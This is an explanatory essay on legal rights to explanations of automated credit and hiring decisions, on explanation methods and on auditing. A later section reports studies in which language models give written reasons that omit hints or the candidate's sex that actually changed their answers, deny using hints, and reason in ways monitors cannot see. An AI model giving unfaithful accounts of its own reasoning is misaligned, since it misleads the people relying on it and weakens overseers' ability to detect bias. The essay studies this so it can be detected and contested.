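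### The right to an explanation in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when an organisation makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. They can usually ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", but for years it was unclear how much information that meant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria required companies to disclose only the general weight of each factor, not how the factors produced an individual result.

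The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

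The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

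In the loan example, a lender might meet its duty by writing that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $64,000. The statement is true and easy to understand, but it doesn't expose the mistake. The GDPR also gives people the right to obtain a copy of their personal data, which would expose the mistake by showing a debt of $30,000. The court confirmed that checking the data's accuracy belongs under this right, not under the right to an explanation. According to the judgment, access also helps people use their rights to correction and compensation.

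Another advantage of the right to a copy is that it applies even if a person made the decision. The right to an explanation is harder to claim if a human reviewer confirmed the refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends is therefore unlikely to defeat the right to an explanation, but one who seriously reconsiders each application might.

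Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this argument must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not set a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

This procedure could also help someone check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave each of CK's details, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. A judge could examine other people's scores privately and compare them with what the agency had told CK. The Court of Justice left it to the Austrian court to decide what CK herself should receive.

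### Article 86 and consumer credit

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a lender could not avoid it by showing that a person reviewed the decision.

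It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The delay that postponed the Act's logging duties to December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, which suggests that it took effect in August 2026 as planned. But a lender could argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so no system counts as high-risk yet.

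For loans the question may not matter much, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right it grants. Górski argues that the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive does provide it. That directive, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their personal data, which must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. That may go slightly too far, because Article 86 could still cover anything the directive leaves out.

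The applicant may get more help from the directive's requirement that lenders base the assessment on "relevant and accurate information" about the consumer's finances. A European lender that relied on a false debt figure would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement. The applicant could cite the rule as a standard of care, though national law would determine whether they could claim compensation.

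### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons. Telling them that they missed the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

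The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. For instance, a lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. As with SHAP, changing the comparison group can change the main reason. The invented lender has only two inputs and could list both, but a lender with 200 inputs could follow the rule without ever mentioning debt.

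Even a letter that gives "too much debt" as the reason might not state the figure. If the lender relied on a credit report, another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. Seeing the data is the surest way for the applicant to find the mistake, in America as in Europe.

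### Explanations for different purposes

Engineers developed most explanation methods to help them understand and improve models. An applicant or a lawyer has other questions.

| Who is asking | What they want to know | What would answer it in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How does the model behave? | The weights on income and debt |
| Applicant who accepts the refusal | What should I change? | A counterfactual, such as an income of $64,000 |
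| Lawyer | Was the decision wrong? | The true debt, and a replay showing a score of 0.81 |
| Lawyer | Was it unlawful? | Whether the lender used a forbidden characteristic or broke a specific legal duty |
| Lawyer | Was it careless? | What the lender knew about the supplier's mistakes, and what checks it could have made |

Explanation methods are most useful for the first two questions. They can also help with the others, especially if a model uses race or sex directly, but analyzing the formula cannot show whether the lender had received complaints about its data supplier.

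The lender also has little reason to help the applicant's lawyer. *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that most people who request an explanation have interests opposed to those of the organisation supplying it. The organisation usually chooses the method, its settings and the comparison data. Different choices give different explanations, and often no objective standard identifies the right one. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the transparency that the law is meant to provide.

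If the lender suspected that its debt data were unreliable, it could send everyone the income counterfactual without lying or building a deceptive model. Regulators could limit this by prescribing the method and the comparison group, and judges can let the applicant's expert choose them. The objection is therefore strongest when the lender alone decides what to disclose, as it usually does before anyone sues.

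### An error somewhere near the applicant

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make an organisation reverse its decision. They distinguish contestability from recourse. Someone who is refused a loan and seeks recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know how to get a loan next time, whereas someone who contests the refusal believes it was wrong.

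They judge the lender by its own standards. Suppose it wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ. Let y be 1 if this applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let x stand for the applicant's true details and p(x) for the true chance that someone with those details repays. The lender has only an estimate of that chance, p̂, and the details in its records, x̃. A decision can then be right or wrong in different senses:

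- It is right in fact if the lender approves exactly when y = 1.
- It is right on the evidence if the lender approves exactly when p(x) > τ.
- What the lender actually does is approve when p̂(x̃) > τ.

From these definitions, Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the refused applicant can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | They would in fact have repaid |
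| Epistemic contestability | Their true details justified approval at the lender's own threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The system makes the wrong decision for someone with similar details |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar details, though the decision may be right |

Only the top two levels are grounds for reversing the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods, even when combined with a correct intuition about lending, can establish only the bottom two. They match each method with an intuition that its results might contradict. A counterfactual can show that the system treats very similar people differently. LIME can show that an input pushes the score in the wrong direction. An anchor can show that the system refuses people who have a sufficient reason for approval.

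For example, they trained a decision tree on German credit data and found an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks and been refused. The tree would have approved a request for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 marks more should help, so the model is probably making a mistake, but the mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

A simpler example in the appendix shows how this can happen. Each applicant has a single feature between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model doubles the chance for anyone below 0.5, so it estimates 0.40 for someone at 0.20 and 0.52 for someone at 0.26. It refuses the first and approves the second. The two applicants are similar and should get the same decision, which is a refusal. The person at 0.20 has found a real error, but correcting it would not change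 their own result.

The German example is somewhat unfair to explanation methods, because no sensible lender would use that tree. It classified 68% of the people in the test data correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. The logical point still holds for better models. Evidence that a system treats similar people differently is weaker than it looks, since any threshold has this effect. The invented lender would approve a debt of $12,500 and refuse one of $12,501 even if its formula were perfect.

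### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence: wrong input values, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and important facts that the model did not use.

Wrong input values fit the loan example best. The applicant would need to see the recorded data, prove the true debt, and get enough access to the model to run it with the corrected figure. With that figure, the score rises from 0.73 to 0.81, which is enough for approval. This proves the refusal wrong only if the model is right about the corrected application, but the lender can't easily dispute that after relying on the same model to refuse the loan.

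The idea behind conflicting predictions is that developers could usually have produced many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. The choice between them can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used in training. Suppose the provider trains 100 such models, and 30 of them would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would refuse. If approval is right on the evidence, 70% of the models are wrong about this applicant. If refusal is right, 30% are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen model makes the wrong decision is therefore at least

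min(30%, 70%) = 30%

This is a good reason to doubt a refusal. However, the guaranteed minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50%, and disagreement between models cannot by itself prove on the balance of probabilities that a decision was wrong. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are correct. If they included a false debt of $30,000, all 100 models might refuse the applicant, and their agreement would make the refusal look more reliable than it was.

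Evidence about neglected facts, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, can help when the data and the model are both sound. The lender's formula ignores savings, so an applicant who really did owe $30,000 might show that they also had $40,000 in the bank. They would have to persuade the lender that the savings mattered, because nobody has a model that includes them.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works only if the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose 90 out of 100 applicants would repay, and the lender approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Knowing nothing else about them, it approves all 100 and makes 10 mistakes. It then learns that 60 of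 them are certain to repay and that the other 40 each have a 75% chance. It refuses those 40, and makes 30 mistakes because 30 of them would have repaid.

The lender may still prefer the second result, since a threshold of 80% implies that it considers a bad loan four times as costly as a wrongful refusal. By that measure, its losses fall from 40 units to 30. More evidence therefore improves decisions if mistakes are weighted as the lender weights them, but it can also lead to more wrongful refusals.

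Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. Their case is strong for the recorded data, which people can obtain under the right of access, and reasonable for neglected facts, because people have a right to express their point of view. It is weaker for conflicting models, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied but does not oblige a lender to train 99 other models.

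Even proof that the refusal was wrong would not establish that the lender was careless, because a reasonable check might not have revealed the mistake.

### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) are more hopeful about explanations. They consider several reasons for contesting a decision and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal each one.

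Counterfactuals work best in discrimination cases. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, that may be enough to contest the decision. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his disorder caused the poor result and did not affect his ability to do the work.

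The organisation is unlikely to volunteer a counterfactual that involves a forbidden characteristic. Software that advises people on how to succeed next time should concentrate on things they can change, such as their experience, and few of the forbidden characteristics can be changed. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden characteristic, even if a smaller change elsewhere would also have reversed the decision.

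It may also be necessary to test combinations. A system might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Changing one characteristic at a time would miss this. If there are n forbidden characteristics with two possible values each, there are

2ⁿ − 1

combinations to test. That is 3 for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. A computer could run 1,023 tests quickly, but few people could make sense of a letter listing the results.

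A counterfactual can also suggest that a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and iron deficiency can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps only if he or someone advising him knows this.

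Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. They imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would notice the error if the bank mentioned the ratio it required, but nothing guarantees that it would. It's simpler to show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

Huang and Grote mainly propose letting people query the model with their own questions, several times if necessary. Like the right Stewart proposes, this prevents the organisation from selecting only harmless explanations. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, partly because people could otherwise reconstruct the model or infer private information. Someone could work out a formula as simple as the lender's from three well-chosen queries.

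People may also not know what to ask. Behm, for example, might not have realised that his disorder was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge should help people choose their queries. That would make counterfactuals much more useful, but they would no longer be cheap, which is their main attraction for organisations.

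### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Companies that must comply with Article 86 may want to know which explanation method to use. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods that appear in at least ten of 30 recent surveys. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and brevity. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one.

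A legal expert on the team judged which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, an explanation should include all the factors that mattered and no others, remain stable when the input changes slightly, and be brief. It should also resist manipulation to some extent, so that property got half weight. The researchers divided each rating by five and averaged the results within three groups, then across them. Their published ratings give these scores for the better-known methods:

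| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, which produces counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking stayed the same. They did not vary the ratings, which are more doubtful. SHAP received 4 out of 5 for both stability and resistance to manipulation. But one of the robustness tests described earlier put SHAP far below its cut-off for instability, and Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models whose SHAP explanations looked harmless. If both ratings were 1, SHAP's overall score would fall to 0.60, below the scores for anchors and DiCE.

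Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. It also does not show that an explanation would help the applicant, because none of the seven properties concerns the accuracy of the recorded data. SHAP would score 0.80 even if the lender had used another person's debts. Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, not just of the model's output. For the loan, that should surely include the lender's threshold and what its reviewer did, which SHAP values do not show.

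### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks lenders should not send consumers technical explanations at all. The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge defends a decision by setting out the facts and the law and showing how the decision follows from them. Górski wants lenders to defend a refusal similarly, by setting out the facts of the application, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that connects them to the refusal.

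Bibal and colleagues note that European law already requires administrative authorities to give the factual and legal grounds for their decisions, and that judges must also answer the parties' arguments. Górski's broad reading of the Consumer Credit Directive would in effect require private lenders to meet part of this duty to give grounds.

A justification of this kind would be more useful to the applicant than a list of SHAP values. The lender would have to state that it believed the debt was $30,000, and the applicant could see immediately that this was false. The justification would also commit the lender to a reason that a court could examine. If the lender said it set the threshold at 0.80 because of recent losses, the applicant's lawyer could ask for evidence of those losses.

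A persuasive justification may not be the real reason for a decision. A lender whose model had relied on race could still write a plausible letter about income and debt. Only records of what the system did, or tests of the system, could show that the letter was false. A court dealing with a negligence claim needs to know both how the system reached its decision and what reasons the lender gives, because the actual process is evidence of causation and the lender's reasons are evidence of whether it took enough care.

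### Explanations as grounds for a review

Freiesleben and colleagues set a high standard by asking what would justify reversing a decision. Huang and Grote point out that evidence too weak to overturn a decision can still justify reviewing it, and they base their account of contestability on this lower standard. For them, an explanation is sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error.

The best defence of explanations is that they can give people grounds to request evidence, which matches how courts work. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a claimant needs only a plausible case to obtain disclosure. If a lender's letter says it would have approved an application had the debt been $12,500, an applicant who owes $10,000 has good grounds to ask for the recorded data and a replay of the decision, even though the letter does not prove that anyone was careless.

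Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error near the applicant can be a starting point, but they call it a very weak signal because most models have errors somewhere. How weak it is depends on how often explanations of correct decisions also look suspicious. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and explanations look suspicious for 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. There would then be 125 suspicious cases, 30 of them wrong refusals. Only 24% of the suspicious cases would be mistakes, so it would be foolish to reverse them all. But a suspicious case would still be almost five times as likely to be a mistake as a refusal picked at random, which is a good reason to check it if a review takes little effort.

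The other 20 wrong refusals would come with explanations that looked normal. A reasonable-sounding explanation should therefore not allow a lender to refuse a review, particularly if the lender chose the explanation.

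## Using a language model's stated reasons as evidence

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen CVs for a programming job. The model rejects a candidate, Danielle Reed, and its output gives her having only three years' experience as the reason. That explanation looks like a witness statement, and a lawyer might be tempted to treat it as one.

A human witness describes something they remember, has to answer follow-up questions, and risks punishment for lying. A language model produces its reasons as it produces any other text, one word at a time, based on the words that came before. Training makes the reasons fluent and relevant but doesn't ensure that they had anything to do with the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls reasons unconnected to the decision "a fabricated paper trail".

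The value of a stated reason as evidence depends partly on when the model produced it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text as it generates the answer, so the text can affect the decision. An explanation that it writes afterwards, when someone asks, can't have affected that decision. Investigators can also bypass the model's account and examine the calculations inside the network.

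*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three tests for written reasoning. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if changing it would change the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Reasoning about Danielle's experience could pass the first two tests but fail the third, for example if her name influenced what the model wrote about her experience.

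### Whether written reasoning reveals what changed the answer

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early experiment from 2023 by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the multiple-choice example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The reasoning they wrote never mentioned the pattern and instead gave a justification for whichever answer they had picked.

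In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar study on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. Another AI model judged that the reasoning showed the answer's dependence on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relationship to their size, and it also varied with the type of hint.

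| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers whose reasoning revealed the hint |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

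These percentages depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 74.8% in Young's and 59% in a third study cited by Barez and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference from Anthropic's result. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case reasoning that didn't attribute the answer to the hint was accurate.

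Researchers also disagree about whether hint tests are fair. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem, but they think any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning is dangerous. The omission matters to a court whether or not it counts as unfaithful, because someone looking for the cause of a decision needs to know about the hint.

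In the experiment most relevant to Danielle, Karvonen and Marks (2025, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*) changed the names on real CVs to suggest a different race or sex. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate worked well. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name or other signals of race or sex changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or sex for any of them.

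The instructions not to discriminate may have made the model less likely to mention race or sex, so the result might be different without them. But employers are likely to include such instructions, and when they do, the lack of any mention is very weak evidence that race or sex had no influence. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that Danielle's name affected the result. If reasoning revealed such influences 70% of the time, as it did on average in Young's study, finding no mention of her sex would reduce the suspicion to about 7%. If it revealed them only 5% of the time, which is about the highest plausible rate given none out of 63, the suspicion would still be 19%. Reasoning that did give her sex as a ground for rejection would be much stronger evidence, though the investigator should still test it.

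### Why screening a CV may not need written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needed it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of reasoning to task difficulty.

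Models now need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute warned in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down.

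Screening CVs differs from solving maths problems, but a recruiter can usually screen a CV in a few minutes. A current model probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning to decide whether three years' experience is enough, so the reasoning it gives may be a justification for a decision it would have reached without writing it.

### Reasons given afterwards

Asking the model later why it rejected Danielle produces even weaker evidence. The model has no record of the decision beyond what is in the new prompt, and the provider may have replaced the model with a newer version. The wording of the question can also suggest the answer.

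A model may wrongly describe how it reached an answer it has just given. Barez and colleagues recount a study in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network combined a calculation with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models used a hint in a question to answer it, then denied seeing any hint.

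A model might still have special access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained the other model to make the same predictions from the same data. The other model predicted just as well, so there was no sign of special access. Earlier studies had mixed results, and larger models might do better. For now, a lawyer has little reason to prefer a model's account of itself to an outsider's informed guess.

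A reason given after the fact can be useful if it implies a prediction that someone can check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests counterfactual explanations from ten models in this way. If the model's reply was that Danielle would have got an interview with five years' experience, the investigator could edit the CV, run the model again, and use the result as evidence instead of the reply.

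### What tracing inside the network can show

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can compare activations across many prompts to find patterns that correspond to concepts such as a person's sex. They can then alter a pattern and see whether the output changes, which is better evidence of a cause than the pattern's presence alone.

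Karvonen and Marks did this to reduce bias in hiring. For each layer of the network, they compared the average activations for male and female candidates, and used the difference to define a direction u. They then adjusted each set of activations v as follows:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the male and female averages. The adjustment moves every candidate to the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell men from women. The researchers did the same for race. Differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%.

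If the same adjustment turned Danielle's rejection into an interview, that would suggest that her sex had affected the decision. But the adjustment can have side effects. It lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 percentage points, so an expert would have to show that such effects did not cause the change in Danielle's result. The expert would also need access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models rarely give.

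Methods that only read activations have a different weakness. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave an AI model the record of another model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Adding reports from three tools that read the other model's activations did not improve its predictions. The reports usually mentioned both the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's reports explicitly stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour.

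Similar tools have worked well at uncovering unusual behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models, so they may be more useful for finding a hidden defect than for explaining one ordinary rejection. Barez and colleagues say that the most detailed methods are hard to use on large models, while less demanding ones give only rough or correlational results. At present, internal evidence about a single decision is best used to suggest or support a test on the inputs.

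### Testing the reason for Danielle's rejection

*Position* (2026) describes testing written reasoning directly by changing the factor that the reasoning treats as decisive and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. For Danielle, an investigator could combine this test with several other checks.

| Check | Would support the stated reason | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reason with the CV and the job advert | The CV shows three years and the advert asks for five | The CV shows six years, or the advert sets no minimum |
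| Run the same CV many times | Most rejections come with the same reason | The reason keeps changing |
| Change only the experience | Rejections fall sharply | Rejections hardly change |
| Change only the name | Rejections hardly change | Rejections fall sharply |
| Change something irrelevant, such as the layout | Rejections hardly change | Rejections change as much as they do when the experience changes |
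| Delete the reasoning about experience and let the model finish | Rejections fall | Rejections hardly change |

The last check is the weakest. The model can still read the CV, so it might reject Danielle for her experience even after the sentence is deleted. Deleting text can also leave reasoning so unlike the model's own that the model behaves unpredictably.

In the other runs, changing three years to six also means editing the dates of Danielle's jobs, or the model might reject her for the inconsistency. Changing the name may not hide her sex if the CV also mentions a women's college. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates with links to historically Black colleges even without names to suggest their race.

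The prompt must also stay the same. In one of their tests, three models showed racial bias of 6–9% when they answered directly, but no measurable bias when they wrote out their reasoning first. The investigator also needs the original version of the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between generations of models. An expert who tested a newer version might therefore find the opposite bias.

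Suppose the investigator gets all this right and runs four versions of the CV 100 times each.

| Name | Experience | Rejections in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Danielle | Three years | 80 |
| Danielle | Six years | 30 |
| Daniel | Three years | 50 |
| Daniel | Six years | 28 |

The stated reason is true, because more experience would have helped Danielle a great deal. But the model counted having three years' experience much more heavily against a woman than against a man. The difference of 30 rejections is too large to plausibly be chance (95% confidence interval about 17 to 43). Someone who tested only the effect of experience would have confirmed the model's reason and missed the discrimination.

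The chance that Danielle's lack of experience caused this rejection is at least 63%, calculated by the method used for the loan refusal. The chance that her name caused it is between 38% and 63% based on the rates alone, so they cannot show that her name was more likely than not a but-for cause. The rates could still help her in a discrimination claim, where such a large difference might shift the burden of proof to the employer.

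### What the reviewer was told

A stated reason can be good evidence of what a person read, even if it is poor evidence of why the model made its decision. Suppose a recruiter confirmed Danielle's rejection after reading that she had only three years' experience. If the CV on the same screen showed six, the recruiter could have noticed the mistake and may have been careless. If the CV showed three, nothing on the screen would have suggested that her name mattered, and the recruiter would be hard to blame for accepting the reason.

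It would also be unfair to expect a recruiter to be more sceptical of a model's stated reasons than experts are. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers involving written reasoning depended on that reasoning being a faithful account of what the model did.

The recruiter may not have seen all the text, however, because many systems separate the model's reasoning from the answer the user reads. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of influenced cases, but the answer mentioned it in only about 28.6%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of cases and in none of its answers.

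The employer's files might therefore contain a warning that never reached the recruiter. If the model's reasoning referred to Danielle's sex but the recruiter's screen showed only her lack of experience, the recruiter would have a good defence. The employer's defence would be weaker if its managers could read the reasoning but never checked it. To decide who was at fault, a court would need the reasoning, the explanation and a record of which one the screen displayed.

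## Testing the system behind the decision

A replay can establish why the lender refused one applicant, but not whether the system regularly makes the same mistake. An auditor examines many decisions together and can measure how often the system is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for some groups of people. The auditor may also find out what the organisation knew about a problem, or would have known if it had looked, and a negligence claim can depend on this.

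Suppose an auditor picks 500 of the lender's refusals at random and compares the supplier's debt figures with the applicants' own statements. The figure is wrong in 40 cases, and rerunning those cases with the true figure turns 15 refusals into approvals. About 3% of refusals are mistakes of this kind. If the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, that is about 300 people, or between 200 and 500 allowing for sampling error. Nobody could learn this error rate from one applicant's file. If the lender read the auditor's report in March and was still buying the figures unchecked in June, it would have trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care over a June application.

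An auditor can count the borrowers who defaulted but not the refused applicants who would have repaid, because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. A model can therefore look accurate while turning away thousands of good borrowers.

### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the criterion. The auditor decides what will count as a failure before seeing any results, because otherwise the company can look for a test that it passes.
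2. Obtain access to whatever the criterion requires, such as past decisions, the model or internal emails.
3. Choose the sample from the full list of decisions, over a stated period and for a stated version of the model.
4. Run the test, and keep enough detail for someone else to repeat it.
5. Report the results, including what the auditor asked for and did not get.
6. Follow up by checking that the organisation fixed the problem, and test again when the model changes.

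The first step in a hiring process can decide an applicant's result. An employer's CV screen might favour men while its interviews favour women, so that the overall hiring rates are equal. Under the hiring guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, federal agencies usually examine the separate steps only if the whole process has an adverse impact. But the interviews' preference for women doesn't help a woman whom the screen rejected, because she never reached the interview.

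### Comparing approval rates

The same guidelines contain the best-known numerical test, the four-fifths rule. If the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The rule covers employment decisions, but the same calculation works for any decision with two outcomes, such as whether to approve a loan.

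Suppose the lender approved 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 84 of 200 from group B. The ratio of the two approval rates is

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

which is below 0.80. The auditor also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between samples this big:

z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √[0.51 × 0.49 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = 3.6

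Here 0.51 is the approval rate for all 400 applicants. If the two groups had the same chance of approval, a gap this large would occur about once in 3,000 audits. Statisticians commonly treat any z above about 2 as significant.

Now suppose the auditor had looked at only 20 applicants from each group.

| | Larger audit | Smaller audit |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 120 of 200 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
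| Group B approved | 84 of 200 (42%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Ratio | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| z-score | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The smaller audit has the worse ratio but much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size at least one time in five. It doesn't clear the lender either, because its figures are compatible with anything from a 10-point advantage for group B to a 50-point advantage for group A.

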